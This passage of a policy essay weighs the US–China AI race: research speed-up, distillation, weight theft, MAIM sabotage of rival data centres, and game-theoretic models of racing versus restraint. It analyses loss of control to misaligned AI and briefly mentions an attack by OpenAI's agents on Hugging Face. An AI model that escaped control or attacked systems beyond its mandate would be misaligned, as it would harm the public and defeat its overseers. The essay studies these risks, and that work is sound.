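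Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to another gap, between benchmarks and the work companies give their models. He compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google did. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

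This is compatible with METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, because an AI system can save researchers a lot of time without completing long projects alone. The estimate supports the first half of Brose's claim, that better AI helps to build better AI, but the second half is true only if that help compounds.

Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. If AI doubles the speed of research once, every later generation takes 6 months. If each generation takes 20% less time than the one before, the tenth takes about seven weeks. Brose's argument depends on something like the second case, but it is an open question whether AI research can keep speeding up if growth in the supply of chips does not.

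Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three links. Better AI does more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the METR findings greatly strengthen the case for the first link. They strengthen the second less, because experiments need chips as well as labour. A doubling in the speed of progress without faster growth in computing power shows that a shortage of chips does not block all such gains, but the shortage could still matter later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, which extra AI researchers cannot replace. Davidson now expects full automation sooner than he did before, but says that whether progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence "could go either way".

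Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A country that reached it a year before its rival would gain one or two extra years' worth of progress at the old pace. That lead would be large but not necessarily permanent.

### The Chinese lag and distillation

Chinese developers were only months behind the American leaders in 2026. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap in one field doesn't measure China's whole AI industry. In *China has subverted the AI race*, Cain (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, ranked third on a broader index at its launch, behind two American systems.

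A constant lag can still come to matter more. If China follows the same path six months behind America and research doubles in speed, those six months contain as much progress as a year did before. America's models would then be further ahead in ability, even though China still reached each stage six months later. The lag itself would grow only if China moved more slowly than America did at the same stage, for instance because it had fewer chips.

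Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be part of the reason the lag is so short. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs much less than discovering how to produce them. Anthropic's claim that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months depends partly on stopping this kind of copying.

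How far the gap could widen depends partly on how much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, they can follow closely but would find it hard to overtake. They would also fall behind if American companies stopped offering their best models to the public, because a laboratory has to query a model to distil it. This is already happening to some degree, since the companies use stronger models internally than they sell. Cutting off access would slow Chinese laboratories less if they rely mostly on their own research.

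Theft could close the gap much faster. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union designs for the bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Brose's unrecoverable lead therefore depends on security as well as research speed, and a country that hurried to get ahead may have spent too little on protecting its work.

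### From a better model to a decisive weapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, the executive who told Trump that America must win the AI war. It distinguishes between two kinds of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals' conventional forces or disable their power grids, but those rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also neutralise that retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly is the kind of decisive advantage on which the racing argument depends.

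*Superintelligence Strategy* gives several ways AI might produce a strategic monopoly. AI could reveal the positions of missile submarines, locate mobile launchers, confuse an enemy's commanders with elaborate deceptions, or make missile defence reliable. A state with the only superintelligence could also speed up all its military research, and might be as far ahead of its rivals as the conquistadors were of the Aztecs.

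An AI lead would probably produce a military advantage sooner in some fields than in others. A cyberattack needs little besides software and access to the target, so a better model could lead to better attacks within weeks. But factories have to build drones, sensors and interceptors, and soldiers have to learn to use them. Even a superintelligent designer would have to wait for tests, materials and construction, although it might shorten those waits. Meanwhile, the rival would be adding to its own forces.

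Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani ask in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence by helping a state destroy its rival's weapons, disrupt their command, or shoot them down. They argue that AI's economic and military benefits will not let one state impose its will on another while nuclear deterrence lasts, and they think deterrence would be very hard to overcome.

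Submarines are hard to find because water blocks light and radio waves within a short distance, and the ocean is noisy. AI could combine weak signals from many sensors and might notice patterns that people miss. But finding a submarine once is of little use. A submarine travelling at five knots that escapes its pursuers for 24 hours could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. An attacker would need to follow every armed submarine at once and destroy them all before any crew could fire.

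Mobile missiles are easier to see, because satellites can photograph roads and AI can search the images much faster than people can. But the missiles can move while an attack is on its way. In the half-hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys launchers within four kilometres, covering the circle takes more than 50 warheads. Roads and terrain reduce that number by limiting where the launcher can go, and it would also fall if the attacker could track the launcher until impact. The defender can respond with decoys, tunnels and irregular movements.

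Missile defence has to stop every warhead that survives a first strike. If 50 warheads are incoming and the defence stops each with 90% probability, the chance of stopping them all is about 0.5%. At 99% it is about 61%, which leaves about a two-in-five chance of losing at least one city. The United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles in 2025, and China had about 600 nuclear warheads. AI might improve the interceptors' aim, but it would also have to help build many more of them, and China could add warheads or send them by other routes.

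In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about a disarming strike and a perfect defence. He stresses that nobody could rehearse either one against the real enemy. Even if a leader were told that a plan had a 99% chance of success, the planners might have missed something, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. Fearon also expects defenders to keep critical systems off networks and find other ways to deliver weapons. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

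These arguments are strongest when AI improves existing sensors and interceptors, and weaker when a superintelligence discovers a kind of attack nobody has thought of, a possibility that Hendrycks and colleagues include as "unknown unknowns". Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. But a government should not run a serious risk of catastrophe just because an unspecified weapon might give it a decisive advantage.

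Leaders' beliefs may also matter more than Fearon's view. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government that fears a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly because it feared a surprise attack that the United States never launched.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, without waiting to find out whether a decisive advantage was possible. Because each state expects this, they argue, none makes the bid. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think superpowers are already in this situation and that governments should maintain it.

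Their escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. **Espionage.** A state reads developers' messages and finds out where their work takes place.
2. **Covert sabotage.** It steals weights, corrupts training data or makes chips fail more often, so that the new model turns out badly.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** It deletes code or disables the cooling and power of a data centre, the building that houses the chips.
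4. **Physical attack.** It strikes data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. **Broader hostilities.** It attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

A state would start with the mildest measures and escalate only if they failed. Covert sabotage would follow the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training an AI model is unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might not know whether a disappointing result came from sabotage or bad luck.

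The likeness to nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | Development of AI that might dominate a rival |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities | The AI project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
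| What must keep working | Weapons that survive a first strike | Spying and sabotage |

Under mutual assured destruction, a state could develop and deploy thousands of weapons without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would punish development itself. This suits the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Misaligned AI could do harm before release, and a state might be unable to retaliate once a rival had gained a decisive lead. MAIM also gives a state a reason to stop a rival that might lose control of its AI, even if the rival has no hostile plans.

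MAIM works only if rivals can detect and disrupt each other's most dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think both are currently possible. Large data centres are visible to satellites, and rivals may be able to spy on the people who work there through a single undisclosed flaw in a phone or office messaging program. Missiles can hit a data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during construction.

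"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that might have encouraged a first strike. It says states should agree to leave their data centres unfortified, build them far from cities and tell each other what would provoke each kind of response. Inspectors would distinguish threatening projects from data centres running ordinary services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets.

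Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as an alternative to a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. They expect China to attack such a project or otherwise escalate. They also think that handing AI research over to AI at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. They cite "better dead than Red" as a warning, because the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They would keep the risk near the three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

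### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Deterrence by sabotage requires a higher chance of success than deterrence by retaliation. Let x be the chance that rivals stop a bid for dominance, W the value of winning and C the cost of being stopped. The bid is not worth making if

x > W / (W + C)

A country that launches a nuclear attack risks losing its own cities. If that loss is 100 times as bad as victory is good, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country whose AI project is stopped may lose only some money and time. If winning is ten times as good as a failed project is bad, the chance of being stopped has to exceed about 91% to deter the project. A rival with a 90% chance of detecting the project in time and a 90% chance of then disabling it has only an 81% chance of stopping it.

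The highest rung of the ladder partly answers this, since a state could threaten something more valuable than the project. If C rose to equal W, a 50% chance of being stopped would be enough. But the threat would then go beyond disabling an AI project, and a leader might doubt that a rival would risk a wider war over a training run.

A project is probably easier to detect when it needs a vast new building than when the important advance is a change in method, which can be developed on a few computers and look like ordinary research. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more espionage and, beyond that, inspections that states would accept because they feared sabotage. A state that knows it is being watched might plausibly agree to this, but one that believed it had hidden its project would have less reason to let inspectors in.

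There is also no obvious moment at which an AI project becomes threatening, because AI's share of research rises gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI conducts entirely by itself, and rivals could treat that as the threshold for acting. But a company could keep a few people in the process and get nearly the same speed, and on METR's estimate AI may already have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic without reaching that threshold. Waiting for full automation could leave rivals too little time to act, while acting earlier would mean attacking companies for using AI to help with research, which all of them do.

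Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection on the artificial general intelligence race, considers this uncertain period the main danger, because states may misjudge each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer, since it would shorten the period. Openness would also help MAIM, but speed would give spies and inspectors less time, and the rivals least sure of their position would have the most reason to keep their work secret.

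If developers spread their computing over many sites, a saboteur has to find and disable more of them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the most advanced training is concentrated in a few large data centres, and suggest AI-assisted inspections if that changes. The TasteVal results make such a change easier to imagine, because a researcher who gets the same result from half the chip time can use a smaller site. A leading developer, however, would more likely use the spare chip time to train a stronger model.

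*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would prevent this by agreement, and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary while gentler methods work. But they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists and criminals. Much of what keeps out criminals, such as better software and checks on employees, also hinders foreign saboteurs, and it is not clear how a company could avoid this.

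Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war because the victim may not notice it, but a leader who blames a failed training run on bad luck learns nothing about the penalty and may try again. An overt attack makes the penalty clearer but gives the victim more reason to retaliate. The victim might also blame the wrong country, as could easily have happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals should make the escalation ladder common knowledge in advance, so that each understands an attack on a data centre as a limited act. Leaders have sometimes recognised limited acts as limited, but nobody has tested whether they would do so after an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable companies by another nuclear power.

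MAIM may therefore be better at making governments cautious than at guaranteeing that none will try for dominance. A government considering a bid would have to expect interference, even if it could not calculate how much. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope that states will use the time to agree on verification. But if sabotage is less certain than they think, MAIM could fail when one side is confident enough to make a bid.

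### How a decisive lead raises both stakes

If a decisive advantage is attainable, a country that comes second in AI could lose its independence. This strengthens the second premise of the racing argument, that a Chinese lead would be bad enough to justify a serious risk.

The same possibility gives China a stronger reason to stop an American lead, by force if necessary. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. An argument for racing that considers only the harm from losing leaves out that reaction. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in work by Kreps and colleagues that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

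The formula for the Cold War choice can show both effects. Now w is the chance of catastrophe if the United States races and w′ the chance if it holds back, while s and v refer to Chinese domination. Racing is the better choice when the expected loss from domination exceeds the extra risk from racing. These figures are again only illustrative, with w′ at 0.05 and s at 0.30:

| Situation | w | v | Expected loss from domination | Extra risk from racing | Better choice |
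|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead brings limited advantages | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.053 | Restraint |
| A lead is decisive, and the rival accepts it | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.053 | Racing |
| A lead is decisive, and the rival may start a war to prevent it | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.158 | Restraint, narrowly |

Advocates of racing usually have the middle row in mind. Moving to the last row requires another ten percentage points of catastrophic risk. That is a large increase, and most attacks on data centres would not lead to nuclear war. But the more power a lead would give America over China, the less reason China has to accept it without resisting.

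Rivals could also respond by neglecting safety. A second Lowy Institute article argues that a winner-takes-all race replaces deterrence with a motive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other side does. This assumes that both governments believe winning is worth the danger. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, they would gain less from winning than they think, and convincing them of that would make both sabotage and haste less attractive.

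In the early 1960s, the United States seriously discussed a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But a Chinese bomb could not disarm the United States, and American leaders could expect to deter China after it had one. Leaders who expected a rival's AI to neutralise their own deterrent would have less reason to hold back.

Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protect it, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, but hidden and fortified data centres may look like preparations for dominance, and they remove the vulnerability that MAIM requires. A threat to retaliate for covert sabotage is hard to make credible when the victim cannot prove who was responsible. Reassurance could mean being open about the project or giving the rival a share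 in its technology, and either would reduce the leader's advantage.

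## Models of an AI race that both rivals can lose

A country that wins the AI race without provoking an attack may still lose to its own misaligned AI, and so may its rival. For most of the Cold War, strategists assumed that retaliation was the main danger to a nuclear attacker. In 1983, scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that an attack might ruin the attacker even if the enemy never fired back.

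### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires. If the smoke rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that cleans the lower air, it could stay there for years. Soot absorbs sunlight, so the upper air would warm while the ground grew dark and cold. Early calculations predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Sagan concluded that smoke from burning Soviet cities could threaten America's survival even if an American first strike succeeded and few Soviet weapons reached the United States. Scientists later called this "self-assured destruction".

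Larger studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme temperatures than the first ones but still found that a war between the superpowers would cool the whole planet. Edward Teller, by then a leading advocate of American nuclear superiority, did not deny that cooling might follow, but said nobody knew enough to predict it. In 2007, university and civilian government scientists calculated that a war between the United States and Russia, with far fewer weapons than in the 1980s, could make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last ice age.

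Scientists at the American weapons laboratories dispute such results, mainly because they doubt that so much soot would rise so high. Ross points out that these laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike possible. That is a reason to check their work closely, but it isn't evidence of how high the soot would rise.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, could not determine how severe the cooling would be. Predicting it requires estimating how many weapons explode, what burns, how high the smoke rises, how the climate responds and what happens to harvests, and the uncertainty grows at every step. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's stockpiles contain, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal. The review considers about half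 more likely, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

Nuclear winter remains a serious possibility after a large war, but an attacker could not be sure of it. This risk gave leaders another reason not to fire, and they could hold fire while keeping their weapons. With AI, a government may face the danger as soon as it builds and runs the system.

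### Why the winner might lose

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, compares the AI race to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a 2026 post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she argues that developers are plainly racing, but it doesn't follow that racing is in their interest or that the fastest will be better off. She made the same point in TIME in 2023, writing that "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

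The image leaves out the risk that the soldiers in a neighbour's horse will attack every city, including one that left its own horse outside. Refusing to build dangerous AI protects a country only if it also makes somebody else's AI less likely to escape control.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should also expect it to be hard to control. A system that could overpower any foreign military could presumably overpower its builder's too, so losing control of it would be a disaster. It would also have to improve very quickly, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on this one.

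Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, and no estimate can be derived from their argument, because a system may be able to defeat its builder without having any goal that leads it to try. But their argument does make it harder to maintain that AI could do enormous damage to China but very little to the United States.

They add that even a controlled superintelligence might end American democracy, because it would give the few people in charge of it as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. It argues that an American monopoly could give a dictator at home the means to impose such rule.

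### Two games with different answers

Advocates of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, but both are worse off if both build than if neither does. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an example in which a side loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes 10 units from the other if it builds alone. The first number in each cell below is A's gain or loss, and the second is B's.

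| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A should build in either case, and so should B, so each loses 1.

Now suppose that if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything they have, again 10 units each. A side that builds alone still gives up 1 unit to do so, but it is now as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10, so its average result is −1.

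| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should still build if B builds, since −6 is better than −10. But if B holds back, A should hold back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

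With other probabilities of catastrophe, Grace's game remains a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, becomes a trust dilemma between 45% and 90%, and above 90% gives a side reason to hold back even against a rival that builds. These thresholds are high because the game treats extinction as no worse than conquest. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works out the lower threshold for any payoffs. If victory is worth W and catastrophe costs D, and building itself is free, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

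W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%.

The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a state that holds back on AI has nothing to retaliate with, unlike a state that keeps nuclear weapons without firing them. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The formula shows that this conclusion is wrong for anyone who thinks the harm of doom far exceeds the benefit of victory. The formula also doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race.

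Ash's worry still applies in another form, because the trust needed for restraint depends on how bad it is to lose. In Grace's second table, A should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that B will. Katzke and Futerman's example requires much less confidence. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each side, a mutual race at 1, and the mixed outcomes at 2 and 0. (Their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which contradicts their description of the game, so the two values are probably swapped.) If the side that builds gets the 2, a state needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. From payoffs like these, they infer that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. That follows if being cheated is only slightly worse than a mutual race, but not if it is much worse.

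*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and concludes that both countries will spend too little on safety. The measure has no term for catastrophe, so the result would be the same however dangerous AI was. The model may accurately describe leaders who see defeat as immediate and misalignment as distant, but it doesn't justify that view.

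In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research organisation RAND, present a model that allows for both games. Countries have an incentive to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

### How competition reduces safety

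In the games above, each side either builds or doesn't. Real developers also decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, produced the model on which much of the later work builds. It runs as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a level of capability, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
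3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

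s = μ / (en)

so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, the chances of disaster are:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
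| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These figures are not forecasts. They are so high because, at μ = 1, a team gains as much by abandoning safety as by moving from the lowest capability to the highest. If skill matters more (μ = 4), two hostile teams that know each other's capability face a 23% chance of disaster.

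The effect of enmity is easier to apply to the real world. In this model, a government that regards a Chinese lead as no better than extinction has the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. The effect of information is less obvious. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It defines a race's "decisiveness", which is different from a decisive advantage, as how reliably a small lead wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up each precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more.

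Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding about information. When states learn how capable their rivals are, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. Openness between the United States and China, which Hendrycks and colleagues want for deterrence, might therefore backfire if the two were nearly level and a small lead settled the race.

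### The AI choice with numbers

To adapt the Cold War formula to AI, let p be the chance of losing control, whoever builds the system. Let q be the chance that one's own side leads if control holds, and v the value of an outcome led by the rival. As before, a good outcome led by one's own side is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. The value of a policy is then

(1 − p)(q + (1 − q)v)

Some illustrative figures: racing gives an 80% chance of leading and a 20% chance of losing control, while restraint gives 50% and 10%.

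- racing is worth 0.80 × (0.80 + 0.20v), or 0.64 + 0.16v
- restraint is worth 0.90 × (0.50 + 0.50v), or 0.45 + 0.45v

Racing is the better choice if v, the value of a world led by China as a fraction of the value of one led by the United States, is below about 0.66. Someone who puts v at 0.75 should therefore prefer restraint, and someone who puts it at 0.5 should race.

Now suppose that China builds the same system at the same speed whatever the United States does, so restraint leaves p at 0.20. Restraint is then worth 0.40 + 0.40v, and racing is better for every v below 1. Even a small preference for one's own side is enough to favor racing, because the danger is the same either way. The AI choice differs most from the Cold War choice here, since an American pause might leave the chance of losing control unchanged.

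Most real cases would fall somewhere between. The next table shows how far restraint has to reduce the 20% risk to be the better choice, with the chances of leading as before:

| Value of a rival-led outcome (v) | Restraint wins if it cuts the risk to below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | No reduction is enough |

Much of the disagreement about racing therefore depends on the factual question of whether American restraint would lower the risk that both countries share. Restraint might lower it if China slowed down in response, if American safety research made Chinese systems safer, or if Chinese laboratories depended on American models to keep their pace. It would do little if China was determined to go ahead and had its own methods and enough chips.

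The value of v depends partly on what people would do with an AI they controlled. Grace suggests that almost any humans with that much intelligence available to them might create a similarly good world. She reports that her friends disagree, saying that the winners might make some foolish early preference permanent, and that foreign winners might choose a worse one.

### If the rival builds anyway

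In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the pessimistic result with a different argument. Two players in an AI race decide when to deploy. A catastrophe would strike both of them whoever deployed first, so it cancels out when each player compares deploying first with coming second. Fear of coming second then determines when they deploy. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race and that it widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Even a serious accident would not deter them, because the first to succeed would still take everything.

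That last prediction seems too strong as an account of how people behave, because the Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei to favour a slower pace. Tan's cancellation also depends on starting after the race is under way and taking the rival's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues start earlier, when each side can still choose whether to race. At that point, a large enough risk can make restraint stable.

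Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and sharing the winner's gains with the loser. Tan recognises that a disaster might leave no courts to enforce liability, but a developer that cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be small or fatal might be deterred from risking either. Sharing the gains raises v directly.

The cancellation can also fail when both countries go on building. Suppose that each project carries an independent 10% risk. If both proceed, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 19%, and if only China proceeds it is 10%. American restraint then nearly halves the danger even though China hasn't slowed. With these risks in the formula above, racing is the better choice only if v is below about 0.69. This doesn't apply if the first superintelligence prevents all later ones, because then only the winner's project matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume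 that only the winner's project matters, and so does *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a state may have reason to hold back even against a rival that races. In their model, racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, though less often. With two equally capable rivals and the largest possible advantage for the winner, their formulas translate into these thresholds for v:

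| | Both states race if v is below | A state pauses even if its rival races if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| Small leads count for more | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Luck counts for more | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses only if it expects the other to.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike Tan's, a cautious state can win and then deploy a safe system, so its caution lowers the shared risk. If small leads count for more, the cautious state wins about 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that races. But Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes the risk completely, which makes restraint look better than it probably is. The states in their model also choose only once, whereas governments would have to choose repeatedly as the technology developed.

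### Whether a careful leader should race

Some people argue that the danger of misalignment is a reason to race. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, they say, it should be the developer most likely to keep control of it. Anthropic's doubts about safety testing in Chinese laboratories support this argument, which is strong if one side is much more careful than the other.

The formula can show this by giving the two countries separate risks. Suppose that an American system would escape control 10% of the time and a Chinese one 30%. If speed has no effect on either figure, racing is the better choice for every v, because it makes the safer builder more likely to win. But hurrying may use up some of the care that justified it:

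| | American risk when racing | American risk with restraint | Chinese risk if America races | Chinese risk if America holds back | Racing wins if v is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed does not affect care | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | Always wins |
| Racing makes America less careful | 25% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.71 |
| American restraint also makes China more careful | 25% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.58 |

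In the second row, the United States is still more careful than its rival, but that is no longer enough to decide the question.

In TIME, Grace answers the argument by imagining a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice, but that Bob might run anyway and "I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Even if this runner is lighter on their feet than Bob, the ice may still break.

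She also built a model to test the intuition. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is more likely to misuse a victory. Putting all of one's effort into safety reduces one's chance of winning from 50% to zero. That is still the best choice in the model, even though these conditions seem to favour racing, because half the benefit of the safety work passes to the rival, who then wins with a much safer system. The result depends heavily on how much of the benefit the rival receives. If the rival ignored the research or could not use it, the sacrifice would achieve little.

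The size of the lead also matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. This supports Anthropic's case for a large lead, provided the leader uses that lead to take precautions.

A lead may also make the other side more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. The state that is behind waits if it is not very capable or if the two sides are only moderately hostile. If it is capable and very hostile, it will risk deploying an unsafe version to get ahead, and the risk to both sides falls if it catches up. China is only months behind in AI, so it looks more like a capable rival, though the two governments partly control how hostile they are to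 each other.

The careful winner's next step is also unclear, since other countries could still build dangerous systems of their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds this gap in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would apparently have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government without intolerable harm. Both steps would be dangerous even for a country that had kept control of its AI.

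### The benefits that restraint would delay

Restraint on AI would also delay its benefits, a drawback that giving up warheads did not have. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could eventually add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion to the world economy each year. If advanced AI would lead to new medical treatments, a ten-year delay could also mean that people who are ill or old die before the treatments they need arrive.

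Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. She gives the example to show that societies often slow down valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human genetic modification, and that restraint on AI would not be unusual. The example supports her point, but it also shows that caution can do harm, because a pause can last far longer than the danger warrants.

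One reply is that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too. In the first set of figures above, with v at 0.8, restraint is worth 0.81 and racing 0.768. Delay would have to reduce the value of a good outcome by more than about 5% to make racing the better choice. A few years' delay probably reduces the value for humanity over several centuries by much less than that, though a person of 80 may lose nearly all of it. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the people making these decisions are not impartial between generations, and that some of them may hope the technology will save them.

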